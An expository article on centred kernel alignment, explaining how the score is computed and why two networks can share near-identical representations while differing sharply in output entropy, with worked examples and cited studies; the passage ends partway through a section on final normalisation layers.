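# Centred kernel alignment and divergent behaviour: why two networks can have similar representations and very different output entropy

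## Hidden states, output layers and output entropy

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs in their internal activity. Researchers use such scores to follow a network through training, to compare wide networks with deep ones, or to check how closely a small network resembles the larger one it was trained to imitate. A score near 1 is limited evidence that two networks behave alike, because one can still spread its predictions over many options while the other is almost certain of a single one. Output entropy, the usual measure of that spread, is calculated from the probabilities at the end of the network, whereas CKA is calculated from activity at an earlier layer.

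### From input to probabilities

A neural network computes its output in layers, each a function that acts on the result of the one before. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write the whole as

f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1

where f_1 acts on the input, f_2 on the result of f_1, and so on up to the last layer, L. Stop after layer l and what you have is a list of D numbers, one for each neuron in that layer. This list is the hidden state of the input at layer l. Run N inputs through the network, stack their hidden states as rows, and the result is an N × D matrix R, the representation of those inputs at that layer. A representation depends on the inputs as well as on the network, so a comparison of two networks needs the same inputs in the same order. A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words),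 and it has a hidden state for every token at every layer, each one shaped by the text that came before.

The end of the chain is simpler than the middle. A matrix W with one column per class, the readout, multiplies the final hidden state h:

z = hW

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score per class. In a language model the classes are all the tokens that might come next, and people also call the readout the unembedding or the output layer. Most current language models are transformers, and these usually rescale h just before the readout. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, gives the step as z = RMSNorm(h)W (in the notation used here), where RMSNorm divides h by the root mean square of its entries, so that every hidden state arrives at the readout with the same length. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

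p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

Output entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how widely the probabilities are spread, in nats if the logarithm is natural. For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The terms −p log p are about 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22, which gives an entropy of 0.83 nats. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 3, or about 1.10, when the probabilities are equal.

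The maximum entropy rises with the number of options, from 3.40 nats for thirty options to 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so an entropy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which options it covers. For a whole passage, entropy must also be averaged over positions. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) does this with its "entropy rate", the entropy per token over the length of an output.

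### Certainty, ranking and accuracy

Entropy describes one network's output, so measuring how far apart two outputs are requires a divergence. The most common is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Here are three imaginary classifiers given the same input; the first is the example above.

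| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (2, 1, 0) | (6, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
| Output entropy (nats) | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Top class | first | first | second |
| KL(A‖·) (nats) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

If the first class is correct, A and B are equally accurate, although B's entropy is about a fourteenth of A's. C has exactly the same entropy as A but gives the wrong answer. The KL divergence between A and B is more than twice that between A and C, even though only C predicts a different class from A.

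KL also depends on direction. Measured from B to A, it is 0.36 instead of 0.94. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence partly for this reason. This divergence is the mean of KL(p‖M) and KL(q‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions p and q. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. By this measure, B and C are almost equally far from A, at 0.11 and 0.10.

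Real language models can differ in entropy as much as A and B do, most clearly when they are two versions of the same model. Base models have learned only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models are the same networks after further training to follow users' requests, often with human feedback. This training also "alters their linguistic profile", according to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025).

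Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured how instruction tuning affects a choice where no answer is better than another. The prompt asked for a random integer, and Ansari computed the probability of each possible answer from the model's token probabilities, without sampling. A uniform distribution over the integers 1 to 30 has an entropy of 3.40 nats. The base version of Gemma-3-4b had an entropy of about 3.35, while the instruction-tuned version had an entropy of 0.003, with almost all its probability on 17. Entropy fell in all 15 pairs of models that gave usable answers, but the size of the drop varied widely. In SmolLM2-1.7B, it fell only from about 3.34 to 3.19.

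The most probable integer also changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three exceptions, entropy dropped from about 2.73 to 0.21 nats, but 17 remained the most probable integer. Comparing only the top answers would therefore have shown no difference between the two versions.

Ansari gave the base models two worked examples to continue, and the tuned models a chat prompt with the start of the answer already in place. This is a sensible way to get a bare number from both, but the inputs differed, so the entropies cannot be paired directly with a comparison of hidden states, which needs matching inputs.

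*Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using both models to score the same passages token by token. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions under one training method and more than 98 per cent under another. Even where it exceeded 0.1, the two models had the same top token about 30 per cent of the time. The size of the gap between two models therefore depends a good deal on which positions one looks at, and an average over all of them can hide a few large disagreements.

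Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested how well divergence predicts changes in a model's top token, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. At each position, Felicio recorded KL, the total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) and whether the top token had changed. The share of changed top tokens followed total variation closely, with a median ratio of 1.05, but the conversion from KL to that share varied fourfold across models and texts. This is partly because a small shift in the logits changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to the shift, while KL grows with the square of the shift.

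The ratio for total variation is an average over many positions under mostly modest perturbations, and it does not hold for single answers. Ansari's figures imply a total variation of at least 0.45 between the two versions of Qwen3-8B on the random-number prompt, even though the top integer is the same for both.

Accuracy is also a separate measure. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, such as KL divergence, which measure how far a compressed model has moved from the original, whether or not the change did harm. Two models can each score 80 per cent on a test but miss different questions.

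### Why outputs compare directly and hidden states do not

The last few paragraphs were all about what Klabunde and colleagues call functional similarity, which is how similar two networks' outputs are on the same inputs. CKA measures representational similarity, which is how similar their hidden states are on the same inputs. The survey treats each as a partial view of a network.

Outputs are easy to compare because their columns have fixed meanings. If the third column is the probability of "cat" in one network, it is the probability of "cat" in the other. Hidden neurons have no such fixed meanings, so neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in another. Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can have entirely different hidden activations.

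The algebra is short. Let Q be a rotation, so that QQᵀ = I. Replace each final hidden state h by hQ, and the readout W by QᵀW. Then

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

and the logits are what they were. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, put numbers on this with a middle layer of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. As the rotation grew, the squared distance between the original and the rotated hidden states climbed to about 700,000 per input. CKA stayed at exactly 1 to machine precision, and a matching change in the later weights would have left the model's output untouched.

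In a full transformer, many matrices act on the same hidden states, so they must all be rotated together to preserve the output. *ARO* reports a test of this on a small, randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters. Applying one shared rotation left the predicted distributions essentially unchanged, while applying a separate random rotation to each matrix shifted them noticeably.

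Rescaling or shifting the hidden states can also be harmless in the same way. If every hidden state doubles in length, halving the readout weights restores the logits. If the same vector is added to every hidden state, the next layer can subtract its effect through a constant term. Anyone comparing two representations must therefore first decide which changes to ignore. A measure is invariant to a change if its score stays the same after that change, and CKA is invariant to rotation, uniform rescaling and shifts.

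Whether a similarity measure should ignore rotation depends on what the numbers represent. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating them destroys the meaning of that axis, so a measure that ignores rotation would be the wrong tool. It would also be wrong for outputs, because a measure that ignores rotation and reflection also ignores swaps between columns, and would treat a network certain of "cat" and a network certain of "dog" as equivalent.

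Rotating a network's hidden states leaves the logits unchanged if the readout is rotated to match, but generally changes them if the readout stays fixed. CKA is the same in both cases because it is computed from the hidden states alone.

Han shows that two models can have closely matching hidden states and very different outputs. Starting from a corrupted language model, Han trained its hidden states back towards those of the original until CKA reached about 0.99 at each layer. Its perplexity, which rises as a model predicts real text less well, was still 100 to 10,000 times the original's, and its top token almost never matched. Training on the original's outputs instead brought perplexity to within about 1 per cent of the original's and agreement on the top token to 98 per cent, without improving the alignment of the hidden states. A corrupted model is a cruder case than two models that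 differ in confidence, but the result shows that a CKA of 0.99 does not guarantee similar behaviour.

In *ReSi*, a benchmark for measures of representational similarity, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) by default compare networks at the final hidden layer, the last one before the readout. They caution that when two networks predict differently, the source may be the representations or the classifier on top of them, and the predictions alone do not show which. If two networks have a high CKA at that layer but very different output entropies, we therefore still need to find out what differs between them and where in the network the difference lies.

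## How centred kernel alignment is computed

Neurons in two networks do not correspond to one another, so CKA compares how the networks represent the same inputs. It measures how similar each input's representation is to every other input's in the first network, does the same in the second, and compares the two tables of similarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. A survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, lists it among the most widely used measures.

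### The steps in order

Centred kernel alignment compares the representations X and Y that two networks produce for the same N inputs, each taken from one chosen layer. X and Y can have different numbers of columns, so a layer of 512 neurons can be compared with a layer of 4,096.

Next, centre the columns: for each neuron, subtract its mean activation over the N inputs. Then multiply each matrix by its own transpose:

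K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of the Gram matrix K is the inner product of the first network's hidden states for inputs i and j, each measured from the average hidden state. It is large and positive if the two hidden states lie in the same direction from the average, and negative if they lie in opposite directions. L is the corresponding matrix for the second network. With N inputs, both matrices are N × N regardless of how many neurons the layers have, and matching entries refer to the same pair of inputs.

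The comparison itself is simple. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the products. Apart from a constant in front, that sum is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians first proposed as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / (N − 1)²

HSIC depends on the size of the activations. If every hidden state in X doubles in length, HSIC quadruples. The last step removes this dependence by dividing by the HSIC of each matrix with itself:

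CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The constant cancels here, so papers can use different constants and still report the same CKA. Lu and colleagues omit it, while Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, use 1/N² and also divide each Gram matrix by its number of neurons, a factor that cancels too.

Lu and colleagues also describe CKA geometrically, as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices when each is treated as one long vector. A cosine changes very little near its maximum, so two matrices can differ noticeably and still have a high CKA. A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. If both matrices are scaled to length 1, the difference between them has a length of 0.14.

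Gram matrices become unwieldy for large test sets, since 10,000 images produce a matrix with 100 million entries. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) therefore average a corrected estimator of HSIC over batches of 256 inputs, and prove that the result converges to the value for the whole set. They use the corrected estimator because the plain formula tends to give values that are too high on small samples. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can remove this bias completely.

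### A second form, and an example

Linear CKA can also do without Gram matrices. Write ‖A‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A. Then, for centred X and Y,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The two forms agree because of a property of the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries: moving the first matrix in a product to the end leaves the trace unchanged. So

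Σ_ij K_ij L_ij = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

and putting X in place of Y, or Y in place of X, gives the two terms in the denominator. Up to a constant, the entries of YᵀX are the covariances between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other. The same score therefore has two descriptions. It measures how well two tables of input similarities match, and it measures how strongly the neurons of the two networks vary together, summed over all pairs of neurons. The second form also shows that CKA cannot be negative, since its numerator is a square. It is cheaper to compute when there are more inputs than neurons.

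Take four inputs and two neurons per network. Y is X with its first axis doubled.

| Input | Hidden state in X | Hidden state in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Every column already has a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing. In K, the inner product of each input with itself is 1. It is −1 between inputs 1 and 2 and between inputs 3 and 4, and 0 for all other pairs. L is the same except that the four entries for inputs 1 and 2 are 4 on the diagonal and −4 off it.

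Multiplying matching entries gives 4 four times for the first pair of inputs and 1 four times for the second, a total of 20. K with itself gives 8, and L with itself gives 64 + 4 = 68. So

CKA = 20 / √(8 × 68) = 20 / √544 ≈ 0.86

The other route gives the same numerator and denominator. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 8 and 2, and YᵀX has 4 and 2. All three matrices have zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 16 + 4 = 20 and the denominator is √8 × √68.

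### What leaves the score at 1 and what lowers it

The invariances of CKA follow from these steps. If Q is a rotation or a reflection, replacing X with XQ gives XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the Gram matrix doesn't change. Reordering the neurons is a special case of this. Multiplying X by a number a multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a², which cancels. Adding the same vector to every hidden state has no effect because centring subtracts it again. If the four points of X were rotated by 45 degrees, moved to three times their distance from the origin and then shifted by (5, 5), their CKA with the original X would still be exactly 1.

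Stretching a single axis is different, as the example shows. If the first axis is s times as long in Y as in X, the score is

CKA = (s² + 1) / √(2(s⁴ + 1))

The CKA is 0.86 for s = 2 and 0.71 for s = 10, and it never falls below 0.707 however large s becomes. Deleting the first axis (s = 0) also gives 0.707, but it maps inputs 1 and 2 to the same point, so no later layer can tell them apart. When s = 2, by contrast, halving the readout weights on the first neuron makes Y produce the same logits as X did with the original weights. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have a CKA of 0.86.

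The score is a cosine, so it equals 1 only when the two centred Gram matrices are proportional. For layers of equal width, this happens only if one representation is a rotated or reflected, rescaled and shifted copy of the other. At 0.99, the representations differ in some further way that the score does not identify.

### Why the largest components dominate

The differences that CKA barely registers are mostly those in directions along which the hidden states vary little. To see this, split each representation into principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which the hidden states spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. For the i-th component of X, let λ_X^i be the sum of the squared positions of all the inputs along it (its variance, up to a constant), and let u_X^i be the list of those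 positions, scaled to length 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA equals

Σ_i Σ_j λ_X^i λ_Y^j ⟨u_X^i, u_Y^j⟩² / (√(Σ_i (λ_X^i)²) · √(Σ_j (λ_Y^j)²))

The term ⟨u_X^i, u_Y^j⟩² lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similarly the two components order and space the inputs. It is weighted by λ_X^i λ_Y^j. In the four-point example, the λ values are 2 and 2 for X, and 8 and 2 for Y. The components match perfectly, so the numerator is 2 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 20.

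If a single component accounts for nearly all the variance in each network, the other terms are negligible and CKA is approximately ⟨u_X^1, u_Y^1⟩², the squared inner product of the two first components.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much each component is worth. They replaced one principal component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance and compared the result with the original. The CKA falls by roughly

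(λ^k)² / Σ_i (λ^i)²

where k is the component they replaced. Because of the squares, small components count for less than their share of the variance. Suppose that one component has 90 per cent of the variance and another has 10 per cent. Turning the second into pure noise destroys all the information it held about the inputs, and the CKA is still 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. The formula matched the scores that Cloos and colleagues measured on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

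They also ran the process in reverse, starting from random numbers and adjusting a synthetic dataset step by step to raise its CKA with the brain recordings. Along the way, they checked whether a linear classifier could read the monkey's task from the synthetic data. The largest component appeared first, and the small ones appeared only at very high scores. In one set of recordings, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even with CKA near 1, the classifier could not identify which one from the synthetic data as accurately as from the real recordings. Because an optimiser built these datasets to score well, they show what a high CKA permits, but not how often two trained networks differ in this way.

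One argument in favour of the weighting is that Kornblith and colleagues found similar large components in networks trained from different random starting weights. One would therefore expect the large components to contain what the networks have in common. They also examined the last layer before the logits in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The layer had 64 neurons, but the two networks agreed along only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA at such a layer mainly reflects those ten directions. Whether the others matter for the output depends on the readout.

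### From choosing kernels to comparing networks

The method is older than its use on neural networks. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. Many learning methods of the 1990s and 2000s needed nothing else from the data, so choosing a good kernel was a large part of the work. In 2001 Cristianini and colleagues proposed kernel alignment as a way to choose between kernels. They compared each kernel's table of similarities with an ideal table made from the correct labels, and preferred the kernel with the closer match.

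Their version had no centring. In *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) argued that this was a serious flaw. In a small example, every point lies at −1 or +1 and its label equals its position. The kernel is the product of two positions plus 1. The classes are easy to separate, but with equal numbers in each, the uncentred alignment is only 0.71. The centred alignment is 1 whatever the proportions. On a real classification task called splice, the uncentred alignment of various kernels had a correlation of −0.45 with their accuracy, so it tended to favour the worse ones. For the centred alignment, the correlation was 0.95.

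These results are about alignment with labels. Cortes and colleagues also proved that a kernel with high centred alignment to the labels admits a good predictor. When CKA compares the hidden states of two networks, neither kernel is computed from labels, so this guarantee does not apply.

Kornblith and colleagues arrived at CKA by considering which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Earlier work by Raghu and colleagues had favoured measures that ignore every invertible linear transformation, including the stretching of single axes. They reasoned that the next layer can undo any such transformation, so it need not affect what the network does. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of neurons, is one such measure.

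Kornblith and colleagues first object that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between nearly all representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Suppose X and Y are two representations of the same shape from layers of this size, each with linearly independent hidden states. Then there is an invertible matrix A with XA = Y, so the measure must give X and Y the same score against any other representation. With 1,000 images and a layer of 4,096 neurons, nearly every representation would count as equivalent to every other, including those of untrained networks.

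Their second objection is that gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along directions of high variance, so stretching an axis changes what a network learns next even if its current output stays the same. This is a good reason to consider scale when studying how networks learn, but a weaker one when asking whether two trained networks give the same answers, since a readout can compensate for a stretched axis.

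They then tested the measures on ten networks with the same ten-layer design, each trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For every layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if it was in the same position. They left out the logits, so choosing at random among the nine remaining layers would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

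| Measure | Correct matches (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without the normalisation) | 22.2 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |

This result depends heavily on the final division, as the low figure for HSIC shows. But CKA did not keep its lead on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with ten translation models, each with 12 sublayers, and took the hidden states at four points within each sublayer. Depending on the point, linear CKA found the right sublayer between 74 and 96 per cent of the time, and the mean squared version of CCA did so between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. CCA did better at three of the four points.

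The test is also about ranking. A measure passes if the corresponding layer scores higher than the other layers, whether that score is 0.6 or 0.99. The test doesn't use the networks' outputs, so it doesn't show how close two networks' predictions are at a given CKA.

### The RBF kernel

So far, the similarity of two inputs has been the inner product of their hidden states, which is the linear kernel. Other kernels work as well. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

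k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel is 1 when two hidden states coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. With this kernel, one centres the Gram matrix by subtracting its row and column means and adding back the overall mean. Cortes and colleagues show that this is the same as centring the features behind the kernel. HSIC and the normalisation are then computed as before. Rotations and shifts still have no effect, because they preserve distances. Rescaling has no effect only if σ grows in proportion to the data, which Kornblith and colleagues ensure by setting σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

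That fraction changes what the score measures. At 0.2, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.000004, so only close neighbours affect the score. At 0.8, their similarity is 0.46. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes CKA with a small bandwidth as a measure of local structure, whereas linear CKA captures global geometry.

RBF CKA and linear CKA converge as the bandwidth σ grows. A large σ makes u small, so exp(−u) is close to 1 − u and each entry is approximately 1 minus a multiple of the squared distance between two inputs. Centring removes the 1, leaving a matrix proportional to the centred linear Gram matrix. Alvarez (2026) shows in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* that the gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The σ required depends on the ratio of the greatest distance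 between any two inputs to the median distance, so a dataset with one distant point needs a wider bandwidth before the scores agree.

In the CIFAR-10 layer-matching test, RBF CKA was right 80.6 per cent of the time with a bandwidth fraction of 0.2 and 99.3 per cent with 0.8, which equalled linear CKA. In the transformers, RBF CKA with a fraction of 0.4 beat linear CKA at all four points. Most studies use the linear kernel, as Kornblith and colleagues do by default. Two CKA figures are comparable only if they use the same kernel and, for RBF CKA, the same bandwidth.

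### Reading a heat map

Papers usually report CKA for every pair of layers rather than a single score. They show the scores as a heatmap, with one network's layers along the bottom and the other's up the side, both ordered from input to output. Brighter cells usually mean higher scores.

If both axes show the same network, the map is symmetric about the diagonal, which is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself. The useful information is how quickly the colour fades away from the diagonal. If the axes show two different networks, the diagonal can fall below 1, and a bright diagonal means that layers at the same depth resemble each other. A bright line at another slope can appear when one network is deeper. Kornblith and colleagues found that the extra layers of a deeper network fit in between those of the shallower one.

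Some patterns come from the network's design. Residual networks have shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output. Nguyen and colleagues trained many such networks and saw a checkerboard pattern in the maps, because the hidden states just after each addition resemble one another more than they resemble those inside the blocks.

A large bright square in the map means that a long run of layers has nearly the same representation. Kornblith and colleagues found one in a network without shortcuts that they had made too deep. Accuracy rose from 93.9 per cent with 10 layers to 94.8 with 18, but was only 91.3 with 66. In the map of the 66-layer network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of each layer, supported this finding because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway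 through the network.

Nguyen and colleagues found similar squares in very wide or deep residual networks and traced them to the variance weighting. Inside the square, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance, and the network passed it on from layer to layer. The square almost disappeared when they removed that component and recomputed CKA. Whether a square appears depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) reports that small networks trained on CIFAR-10 do not have one, but the same networks do when the training set is smaller.

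When Nguyen and colleagues compared separately trained networks, layers outside the squares were often similar, even across different widths and depths, but layers inside the squares were not similar to any layer in the other network. Two networks can therefore have almost identical heat maps when each is compared with itself, but a low CKA with each other across much of their depth.

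## How the score can stay near 1 while output entropy changes

CKA does not depend on the readout, and some changes to the hidden states have little or no effect on it even though the readout passes them on in full. Two networks can therefore have a CKA near 1 and very different entropies in five ways. The worked examples show these one at a time, in networks whose last hidden state goes straight to the readout. Most transformers have a normalisation layer in between, which blocks one of these effects and makes another possible.

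### All hidden states grow by the same factor

Suppose an input has logits (2, 1, 0), and every hidden state in the representation is multiplied by 5. The readout is linear, so the logits become (10, 5, 0). The probability of the first class rises to 0.993, and the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.04 nats. Uniform rescaling doesn't change CKA, so the score between the original and rescaled representations is exactly 1.

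Scaling the logits is equivalent to changing the softmax temperature T. Dividing the logits by a larger T makes a model's choices less predictable, and dividing by a smaller T makes them more predictable. Multiplying by 5 is the same as setting T = 0.2. With T = 5, the logits (2, 1, 0) shrink to (0.4, 0.2, 0) and the entropy rises to 1.09, just below the maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

Rescaling the logits never changes their order, so the top class stays the same and tied logits stay tied. Logits of (2, 2, 0) have an entropy of 0.89 nats, and multiplying them by 5 lowers it only to 0.69, or log 2. If one network splits its probability evenly between two answers and the other puts nearly all of it on one, their logits must differ in more than scale.

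Instruction tuning also makes models more certain on questions that have a right answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), answer entropy fell on every benchmark, for example from 0.430 to 0.131 for a Qwen model on MMLU exam questions and from 0.736 to 0.268 for a Mistral model on CommonsenseQA. A Llama model's accuracy on the ARC-Easy science questions stayed at 82.2 per cent. A change in temperature would also leave accuracy unchanged, but so could many other changes.

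For CKA to stay unchanged, the scaling factor has to be the same for every input. In the earlier four-point example, only the hidden states of inputs 1 and 2 doubled in length, and CKA fell to 0.86. CKA would therefore also fall if a network were more confident on half of its inputs because their hidden states were longer.

### All hidden states move by the same vector

Adding a vector c to every hidden state adds the same vector cW to the logits for every input. Centring removes c, so CKA between the original and shifted states is exactly 1.

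Suppose cW is (0, 0, 6). An input with logits (1, 0, 0) now has logits (1, 0, 6), and its entropy drops from 0.98 to 0.06 nats. Unlike a change of scale, the shift also changes the predicted class, from the first to the third. The same shift makes the network less confident on an input with logits (8, 0, 0). These become (8, 0, 6), the third class gets a probability of 0.12, and the entropy rises from 0.006 to 0.37 nats. Whether the average entropy over a test set rises or falls depends on the mix of inputs.

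Real language models contain a constant of this kind. In GPT-2, the last step of the final normalisation layer adds a learned bias vector to the hidden state. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out that the inner product of this vector with a token's readout column raises or lowers that token's logit by the same amount for every prompt. Two copies of GPT-2 that differed only in this vector would have a CKA of 1 at every layer but favour different tokens.

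### The networks differ where their hidden states vary little

Suppose the hidden states of two networks each vary along two directions. Along the first, which has a variance of 100, each input has the same position in both networks. Along the second, which has a variance of 1, the positions in the two networks are unrelated. In the formula for CKA in terms of principal components, the numerator is 100 × 100 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 10,000 and the denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001, so CKA is 0.9999.

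If the readout uses only the second direction, the two networks' outputs are unrelated, and their average entropy can differ. Say there are two classes, and an input at position t along the second direction gets logits of 3t and −3t. In network A, every input sits at either +1 or −1, so every output has an entropy of 0.017 nats. In network B, three quarters of the inputs sit at 0 and the rest at +2 or −2, which also gives a variance of 1. B gives the two classes equal probability for inputs at 0 and puts nearly all the probability on one class for the others, so its average entropy is 0.52 nats, thirty times that of A.

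This readout is an extreme case. A readout that uses both directions needs weights ten times as large on the second direction for it to move the logits as much as the first. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, provides some evidence from the last step of a language model on whether trained networks rely on such small differences.

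Xu selected the 5 per cent of directions in the final hidden state that the unembedding amplifies least. In ten base models of up to 8 billion parameters, Xu replaced each document's component along these directions with the average component over other documents. For comparison, Xu also made random changes of the same length. The changes along the weak directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but altered the predicted distribution several times as much on average, measured by KL divergence.

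A weak direction can still affect the prediction, because a direction counts as weak if the vocabulary as a whole hardly differs along it, while the prediction depends on a few plausible tokens. Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the ___", where "cup" and "glass" might each have a probability of about a half. Raising one logit by a small amount ε and lowering the other by ε moves the logits a squared distance of 2ε² and gives a KL divergence of about ε²/2. The same change to two implausible tokens covers the same distance but has almost no effect on the prediction. In Xu's models, the weak directions contained several times as much of the difference between the two leading tokens as expected by chance.

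Depending on the model, the weak directions changed the prediction more than random ones in only 47 to 68 per cent of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra increase in loss. The effect also faded when Xu flattened the predictions by raising the temperature, so it mainly applies to models whose predictions are already concentrated on a few tokens.

Xu suggests that linear CKA can miss differences of this kind, but did not test CKA. CKA gives little weight to the directions along which the hidden states vary least, whereas Xu's directions are those that the readout amplifies least. The suggestion therefore also assumes that these directions coincide, which they need not.

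### The hidden states are the same and the readouts differ

If two networks have identical hidden states, CKA is 1 whatever their readouts are. For example, if the hidden state is (2, 1) and the readout copies its two entries to the first two classes and gives the third a logit of 0, the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the entropy is 0.83 nats. A readout with weights five times as large gives logits of (10, 5, 0) and an entropy of 0.04, while one with all its weights at zero gives three equal probabilities and an entropy of 1.10. Swapping the original readout's weights for the first two classes keeps the entropy at 0.83 but changes the predicted class from the first to the second. Freezing a trained network and retraining only its last layer produces two networks with the same hidden states and different readouts.

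If the hidden states stay fixed, adding the same vector to every class's column of readout weights shifts all of an input's logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem which implies that any other change to the readout alters the probabilities for at least some inputs, as long as the hidden states and the differences between the readout's columns both span the whole space.

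Applying the factor of 5 to the hidden states gave the same logits as applying it to the readout. Whether we attribute a network's extra confidence to its hidden states or its readout can therefore be partly a matter of convention.

### A few inputs diverge and the rest do not

So far the difference has affected the whole test set. Suppose instead that the second network matches the first on most inputs but places a fraction ε of them at unrelated positions, with the same overall spread. The covariances between the two networks shrink to about (1 − ε) times their former size, and the covariances within each network stay the same. The numerator of CKA is a sum of squares, so

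CKA ≈ (1 − ε)²

If the two networks diverge on 50 of 10,000 inputs, the diverging fraction ε is 0.005 and CKA is 0.99. On those 50 inputs, one network's output entropy could be 3 nats and the other's close to zero.

The average over all 10,000 inputs would then differ by only 0.015 nats. Even if one network were certain about the 50 inputs and the other spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average would differ by at most 0.06 nats. So a few unusual inputs can explain a large gap on particular prompts, but not why one model is much more certain than another on average.

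The example also assumes that the 50 hidden states stay within the usual range of distances. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving a single point far enough can sharply lower the score. Suppose the hidden states spread evenly over 25 directions, and the hidden state of one typical input out of 10,000 moves further and further away. By their formula, the CKA with the original representation then approaches about 0.0005. Yet the outputs for that input need not change if the next layer ignores the direction of the movement.

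### What the final normalisation layer changes

The normalisation layer before the readout works on one hidden state at a time, whereas CKA centres each neuron across all inputs. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the state's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds the learned bias already mentioned. RMSNorm, used in Llama and Qwen models, omits the subtraction and the bias, and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

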